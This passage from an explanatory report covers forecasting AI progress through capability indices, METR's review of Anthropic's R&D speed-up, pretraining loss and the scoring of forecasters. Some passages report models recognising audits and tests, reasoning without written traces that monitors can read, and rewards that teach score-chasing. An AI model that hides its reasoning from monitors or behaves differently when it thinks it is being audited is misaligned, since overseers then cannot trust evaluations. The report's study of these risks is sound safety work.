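An index's results also depend on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models and combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with Epoch's public data, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Few scores link the two sets of benchmarks, so AECI numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The two indices have also diverged on recent models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the top scores on Epoch's depend mainly on mathematics.

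### From public scores to forecasts

An index score computed from the benchmarks a model has been run on gives a forecast of its scores on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how well this can work, using published scores from about 100 models rather than training new ones. The paper used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations covered about 97% of the variation. Within each model family, these rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how much ability they got from the same compute.

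The researchers could then predict GPT-4's performance as an agent quite precisely from its scores on simpler tests. This is useful when agent tests are slow or expensive, but the model must already exist to take the simpler tests. Forecasting a future model's performance requires first predicting its score on the index.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They extended a trend from release date to Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then fitted a curve from Elo rating to benchmark score. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, they made two forecasts for the beginning of 2026:

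| Set-up | Forecast | Result by the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available agent | 87% | About 81% (Claude Opus 4.5, as Anthropic reported it) | 6 points too high |
| Simple agent with little elicitation | 54% | About 74% (the same model in a minimal agent program) | 20 points too low |

The minimal program may not match the simple agent that Pimpale's team had in mind, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. The team had expected good agent software to add 33 points, but it added about 7. By then, developers were training models to work as agents, so the surrounding software mattered less, as METR also found when it compared simple scaffolds with commercial products. The team had warned that its method ignored recent gains from using more computation when running a model, and that its forecasts might be too conservative. For a safety team, the error in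 the lower forecast was more dangerous, because that forecast implied that only people with sophisticated software could get such results.

Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores directly from compute if they have data on enough models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. This score is close to what a skilled developer could get out of a base model, so it matters more for safety than the average score. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

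The researchers fitted these boundaries to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. A 2-point error is large here, because only 2% of models should have exceeded the boundary, and it could mean that twice as many did. A boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Most of the periods were also only three months long, and the test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods.

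In mathematics, the boundary kept rising as newer models scored higher than older ones with the same compute, so a forecast based on the older models would have been too low. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe could raise the boundary on any benchmark, and a forecaster would notice only once newer models began to beat the old boundary more often than expected.

### Telling a change of pace from noise

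A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, so a good fit can't show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead tested how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it.

The procedure fits a curve to the early data, measures its error on later data, adds one more observation to the fit and repeats. Suppose an index stands at 100, 104, 108, 112, 119 and 126 at six-month intervals. A straight line through the first four values predicts 116 for the fifth and misses by 3 points. Refitted to five values, it predicts 122.4 for the sixth and misses by 3.6. A line that can bend also misses the fifth value by 3 points, because growth is constant over the first four. Refitted to five values with a bend at the fourth, it predicts the sixth exactly. The test can therefore detect a change of pace,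 but only after some delay.

Epoch compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It judged them mainly by their errors in predicting the following six months. It used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It also prepared the data in several ways, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress, and removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

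Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictor used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Fitting the best predictor also requires data from some reasoning models, so it could not have forecast the acceleration before they arrived.

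On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed an acceleration. The three other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. An acceleration on those measures is good evidence of one in cyberattack skills, which are similar, but much weaker evidence of one in persuasion or laboratory planning.

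### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated a later change at one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal benchmark scores, surveys, and data on compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

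METR found that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It tentatively guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without that assistance.

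Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a real risk, but the redactions mean readers must rely almost entirely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

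Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. In Anthropic's earlier illustration, doubling the pace raises a year's gain in effective compute from 9-fold to 81-fold. If compute still triples, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which triples their rate of progress because 27 = 3³.

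Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of progress in algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute),

and tripling it without extra experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which rises to perhaps ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement shouldn't count for much, because that figure depends on how much labour matters relative to experiments. If labour mattered half as much as experiments, the same tripling would take 27 times the labour, and if it mattered twice as much, about 5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself considered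 the polls very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

### Why unreleased models change the trend

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent unreleased models in METR's data, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that without such models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

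Recent models have so much influence because a single jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. Six months after the suspected change, a much larger model adds a one-off 6 points. The index has then gained 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 points in six months, or 27 a year, which looks like a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the old pace then resumes, the gain after a full year is 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. If the faster pace continues, the gain is 27 points. Only models from the second half of the year can distinguish the two cases, and even then the 6-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty in Epoch's score for Gemini 3 Pro.

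Outsiders usually see those models months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic had denied that they had in its public August report.

### Disputes over the speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times, according to 80,000 Hours. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was only the part of METR's case that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The evidence may justify that, but outsiders can't assess it.

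Either view could be right given the published points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and an acceleration, and found that it also fitted well with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's alternative analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, although 80,000 Hours says that almost all of them were near 2.

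METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, so that part of the rise was the scores catching up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a more specific form of catching up. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the best models in the industry should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but they aren't. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later.

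This explanation fits the public data at least as well as AI assistance does. The main argument for AI assistance is that Anthropic's pace changed at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a late gain from reinforcement learning could have produced both the better coding and the steeper line. METR's position is compatible with much of this, because METR attributes the late-2025 acceleration partly to other causes and makes its 80% claim only about the present.

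Rising inputs could explain some of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more researchers, move more of its compute to reinforcement learning or spend more on agents. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Spending on agents is hard to classify because it is both a rising input and a form of AI assistance.

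The cause matters for a forecast even if everyone agrees on the current pace. A company can't keep doubling the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning, so growth from that source must slow. Growth from AI assistance could speed up as the assistants improve. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and isn't confident.

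### Index points have no natural unit

"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Suppose a company's best models score 130, 140 and 160 on the index in successive years, so the second gain is twice the first. If we relabel the scale so that every two points above 140 count as one, and adjust the curves that convert ability into benchmark scores to match, the same models score 130, 140 and 150. The acceleration disappears, but every predicted benchmark score stays the same. The logistic formula is a convenient choice, and the benchmark results can't show that it spaces abilities correctly.

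Task length has a real unit, but whether progress appears to accelerate still depends on the scale. If models' time horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 hours in one year and to 16 hours in the next, it gains 3 hours and then 12, which is acceleration on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, it gains two doublings each year and shows no acceleration. Readers can at least understand what a 16-hour task is and argue about which scale suits the question.

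Some comparisons hold however the index's points are spaced. For example, if one company takes a year to go from 140 to 150 and another takes six months, the second is faster over that range. METR's main comparison depends on the spacing, because Anthropic's recent models cover a higher range of the index than its older ones did. The reported interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include the uncertainty about spacing.

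The index may also be biased. METR warns that it may exaggerate progress, because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Test makers write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and dprkay suggests that this could make progress look like a straight line whatever its true shape.

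A safety team can avoid much of this by converting the index back into a predicted score on a test it cares about. If a hacking test has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, and the best model stands at 160 on the index, that model should score about 27%. If the index rises 14 points a year, the best model would reach 50% in just under nine months. At 28 points a year, it would take a little over four months. These dates assume that the recent pace continues, but the team can check them against the next model's score on the test.

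## Using pretraining loss as an advance signal

A model's index score is available only after its developer has finished the model and run it on the tests. The developer knows the pretraining loss sooner, before reinforcement learning or any testing on tasks, and can use a scaling law to predict it before pretraining starts. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, the usual outside estimates are that the very largest pretraining runs last three to four months, so a reliable prediction of the loss could add that much warning. Working out what a model with a given loss will be able to do is harder than predicting the loss.

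Leading developers normally keep their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its losses going back to GPT-3.5. Microsoft soon published a figure for one of its models, and Anthropic released its series on 4 December.

### Which abilities came at which loss

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. If so, lower pretraining loss should bring new abilities. OpenAI measures the loss on data it keeps out of training, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's code.

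| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

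The middle column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens. It rises by only about ten percentage points from the first ChatGPT to models that produce new results in mathematics.

Pachocki concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. The first four rows are therefore a record of what happened, and only the last is a forecast. That forecast will be hard to score because it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. He is more specific in predicting that, in the same range, models will become more aware of being tested and current methods of auditing their alignment will work less well.

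thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts how much of the improvement came from the lower loss, since OpenAI's models were getting better in many ways at once. To separate the causes, someone would have to give models with different losses the same post-training and then set them the same open problems. Du's team came closer to this with its small models, but its thresholds don't carry over to OpenAI's.

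### The steepening of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models, leaving out one unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A Chinese-language article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

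A forecaster using a scaling law would expect the opposite. If compute grows fivefold a year and α is 0.1, as in the invented example earlier, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by about 15% a year, which means the loss falls by less each year. So either OpenAI changed something important, or the measurements are misleading.

OpenAI attributes the steepening mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In gw's similar but more mundane explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its pretraining problems and could also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw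 doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same losses plotted against training compute. That plot would help show whether OpenAI had used compute more efficiently or just used more of it.

According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data. A small sample alone is unlikely to produce the bend, because every model is predicting the same text. A more plausible cause is that the newer models trained on code more like OpenAI's own, which would improve their loss on this test more than their general capabilities.

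Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the company did not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between those two models. The change came about two years before the bend, so it can't explain the fast recent decline in loss, but it could make the earlier decline look too slow and the speed-up too large.

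The explanation makes a big difference to the forecast. 机器之心 gives the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, as 0.761. These are the times that later released models would take to reach Pachocki's range:

| Assumed pace | Fall per year | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.041 | 18 months | 24 months |
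| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | 33 months | 44 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is the best guide, because it averages the two stalled years with the catch-up that followed. But OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732, nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.70, so anyone preparing for the abilities Pachocki expects would be unwise to count on having 18 months.

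All three rows assume a straight line, but the last reductions in loss may be harder to achieve than that implies. Nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, for OpenAI's code. If α is again 0.1 and OpenAI lowers the loss only by adding compute, then with a floor of 0.3, going from 0.761 to 0.70 would take about 4 times the compute, or 11 months at fivefold growth a year. With a floor of 0.6, it would take about 117 times the compute, or three years. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he also expects each small reduction there to bring a larger leap in intelligence. An apparent slowdown in the loss would therefore not be a good reason to worry less about new capabilities.

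Anthropic's loss curve steepens much less than OpenAI's. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of 0.043 a year since April, or about twice the earlier pace. This slightly overstates the recent pace, because it compares one model's release date with an internal date for the other. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Still, the pace doubled at Anthropic and changed sevenfold at OpenAI, which suggests that much of OpenAI's steepening came from something particular to OpenAI, as gw's account implies.

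### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published that series as part of a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, he sets the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

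| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. That gain is larger than the 16.4-point gap between Anthropic's best internal model in November and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so a forecaster who ranked the two by loss would have put the weaker model ahead.

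Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness, and GPT-4.5 doesn't disprove his claim about latent ability, since OpenAI might have got far more out of the model with the training it gave o3. But an evaluator wants to know what people will be able to do with a model, and that depends on both pretraining and later training. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a strong model, but capabilities may improve even if the loss doesn't change.

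Loss does better among models that a company trains within a few months of each other, presumably because their post-training is similar. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an AECI score of 169.9, and Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4. A straight line through these two points gives predictions for Anthropic's three unreleased models:

| Unreleased model | Loss | Score predicted by the line | Actual AECI |
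|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 178.7 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 183.8 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.2 | 186.3 |

The predictions are all 2 to 3 points too high, which is quite good for so crude a method, though the scores were already published when the predictions were made. A line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 would have done much worse, giving a prediction of 195 for the November model. Even among recent models, a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. The August model had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

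METR's analysis also suggests that the relationship between loss and capability is unstable. 机器之心 reports that METR found no speed-up in the capability index to match the one in OpenAI's loss. So a developer can use loss to forecast the general strength of its next model if it keeps its post-training much the same and often refits the conversion from loss to capability. But it can't tell from the loss whether the model will be strong in hacking, mathematics or something it has never tested.

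### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Microsoft has made the only direct comparison of pretraining loss between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got a loss of 0.819. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The losses can be compared because both companies use the same tokenizer.

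Most companies use different ones, and Suleyman suggests that they may need to report bits per byte instead. To get this from the loss, divide by the average number of bytes in a token and by ln 2:

bits per byte = L ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2).

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.65 with tokens that average 3. The first needs 0.80 ÷ (4 × 0.693), or 0.29 bits per byte, and the second needs 0.31. The second model has the lower loss but is worse at predicting the same text.

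This correction doesn't account for differences in training data. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off its chart because, with their training data, loss on code would be a poor measure of their general ability. A company that trains heavily on code will likewise look strong on a test made of code. A shared test set would need to cover many kinds of text, and every company would have to keep it out of training, which becomes harder to guarantee as more companies get access.

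### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until a concrete milestone showed that they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one. These norms would also cover red-teaming the models' safety cases, which means looking for holes in the arguments that they are safe.

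Limits of this kind have to allow for the time that preparation takes. Loss has no meaningful doubling time, so the earlier formula for a warning threshold becomes

warning loss = danger loss + r × T,

where r is the yearly fall in loss and T the preparation time in years. If 0.69 were the danger level and safeguards took six months, the warning would be due at 0.701 under the pace before 2026. At the recent pace it would be due at 0.768, a level that GPT-6.2 Astra has already passed.

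Loss has a clear advantage over training compute, the measure American law uses now. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less, often much less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

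Kaplan supports publishing losses and coordinating on limits, but he expects a limit on loss to distort the measure. A developer could easily make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the test data's format diverge from the training data's. These changes need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and no customer pays for a low pretraining loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. This is a strong argument against a fixed limit, but it matters much less when a developer uses loss privately as a warning, because manipulating the loss would mislead only that developer.

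He also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a faulty reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, he cites automated audits of four recent models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better), which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Four models is a very small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit.

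OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. OpenAI found that the range of tasks its models can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts this evidence but replies that monitoring models will improve along with the models they monitor. They may, but nobody has shown that they will keep up.

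The two positions are closer than the public argument suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using loss alone and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add an index score after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Both companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees' so that evaluators can test models the public never sees.

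His additions would have caught o3, whereas a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let o3 through. However, a developer can measure an index score only after reinforcement learning, and by then the company may already be running a dangerous model internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a partial remedy in which developers would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

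## Asking forecasters and scoring their predictions

Analysts can extrapolate loss, index scores and task lengths because they have years of measurements. They have no measurements of an ability that no model has shown yet, and few of effects outside the laboratory, such as how much a model helps a novice build a weapon. Even where trends exist, forecasters may have to combine several with no formula for weighting them. For example, the date at which AI takes over a company's programming depends on task length, the growth of compute and how much AI already speeds up research. In these cases, forecasters have to use judgement. If they give a numerical forecast with a deadline, others can later check how good it was.

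### Writing a question and scoring the answers

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule that defines in advance what counts as a yes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 20% chance that within the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra thought the prediction had come true. Readers objected that the agents couldn't have explained their results well enough to publish them. Cotra therefore calls the outcome ambiguous in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026). The rule required both proving theorems and writing about them, and models gained the first ability before the second.

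For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability p. The Brier score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For example, AI Digest, which runs a yearly survey on AI progress, asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. A forecaster who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and one who said 70% scores 0.09. Had OpenAI left the rating alone, the two scores would have been the other way round. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. (The multiple-choice version used earlier would double these figures.)

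Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while claiming certainty would give a worse expected score of 0.30. One question isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so forecasters need to answer many and give a probability for each. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether that 48% hit rate is good, because it would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties.

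For a quantity such as a benchmark score, forecasters give quantiles, for instance a median and a 90th percentile, which they think the result has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If q is the forecast for the quantile at level τ and y is the result, the usual penalty is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

AI Digest's respondents gave a median of 62% for the best 2025 score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles. The result was 82%, so the penalty for the median is 0.5 × 20 = 10. A 90th-percentile forecast of 75% would add a penalty of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and one of 85% would add only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

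Organisers then combine the answers, because individual errors partly cancel. If three people say 10%, 30% and 80%, the median is 30%, the mean is 40%, and averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 37%. Adding forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which is not a meaningful difference, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

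AI forecasters also took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal contest that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Using AI forecasters makes it possible to ask many more questions at low cost. Planners often want conditional forecasts, such as when a model will reach a given level if compute growth halves, but the evidence that AI can forecast these well is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

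### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, but the result was about 50%. Image classifiers' resistance to deliberately altered pictures improved a little less than they expected.

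The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad were even worse. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems won gold in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84.

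By 2025 the errors were much smaller. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of AI Digest's 421 respondents with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
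| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These forecasts were good, though slightly less so than the table suggests. OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, raising the record to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench, so some respondents may have already known about part of the gain they were predicting. On SWE-bench, Pimpale's team had forecast 87% for the best agent by extrapolating trends, so its error was nearly the same as the crowd's.

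The forecasters' error on Cybench is the most relevant to safety. Epoch AI guesses from the respondents' written reasons that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores and so were partly forecasting what companies would disclose.

More recent forecasts of task length have again been too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly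 reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

The same panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 requires 1.37 doublings, which would take about five months at METR's latest rate. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take just under ten months and still happen by early 2027. An expert who says 2030 is therefore predicting a sharp slowdown, perhaps unintentionally.

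### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

AI Digest also asked about effects outside benchmarks, where the forecasts were worse. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance that it would raise its model autonomy rating. OpenAI raised both. Together with the 30% for biological and similar risks, the three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. This result doesn't show that the respondents had any skill, though three questions are too few to show that they lacked it. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

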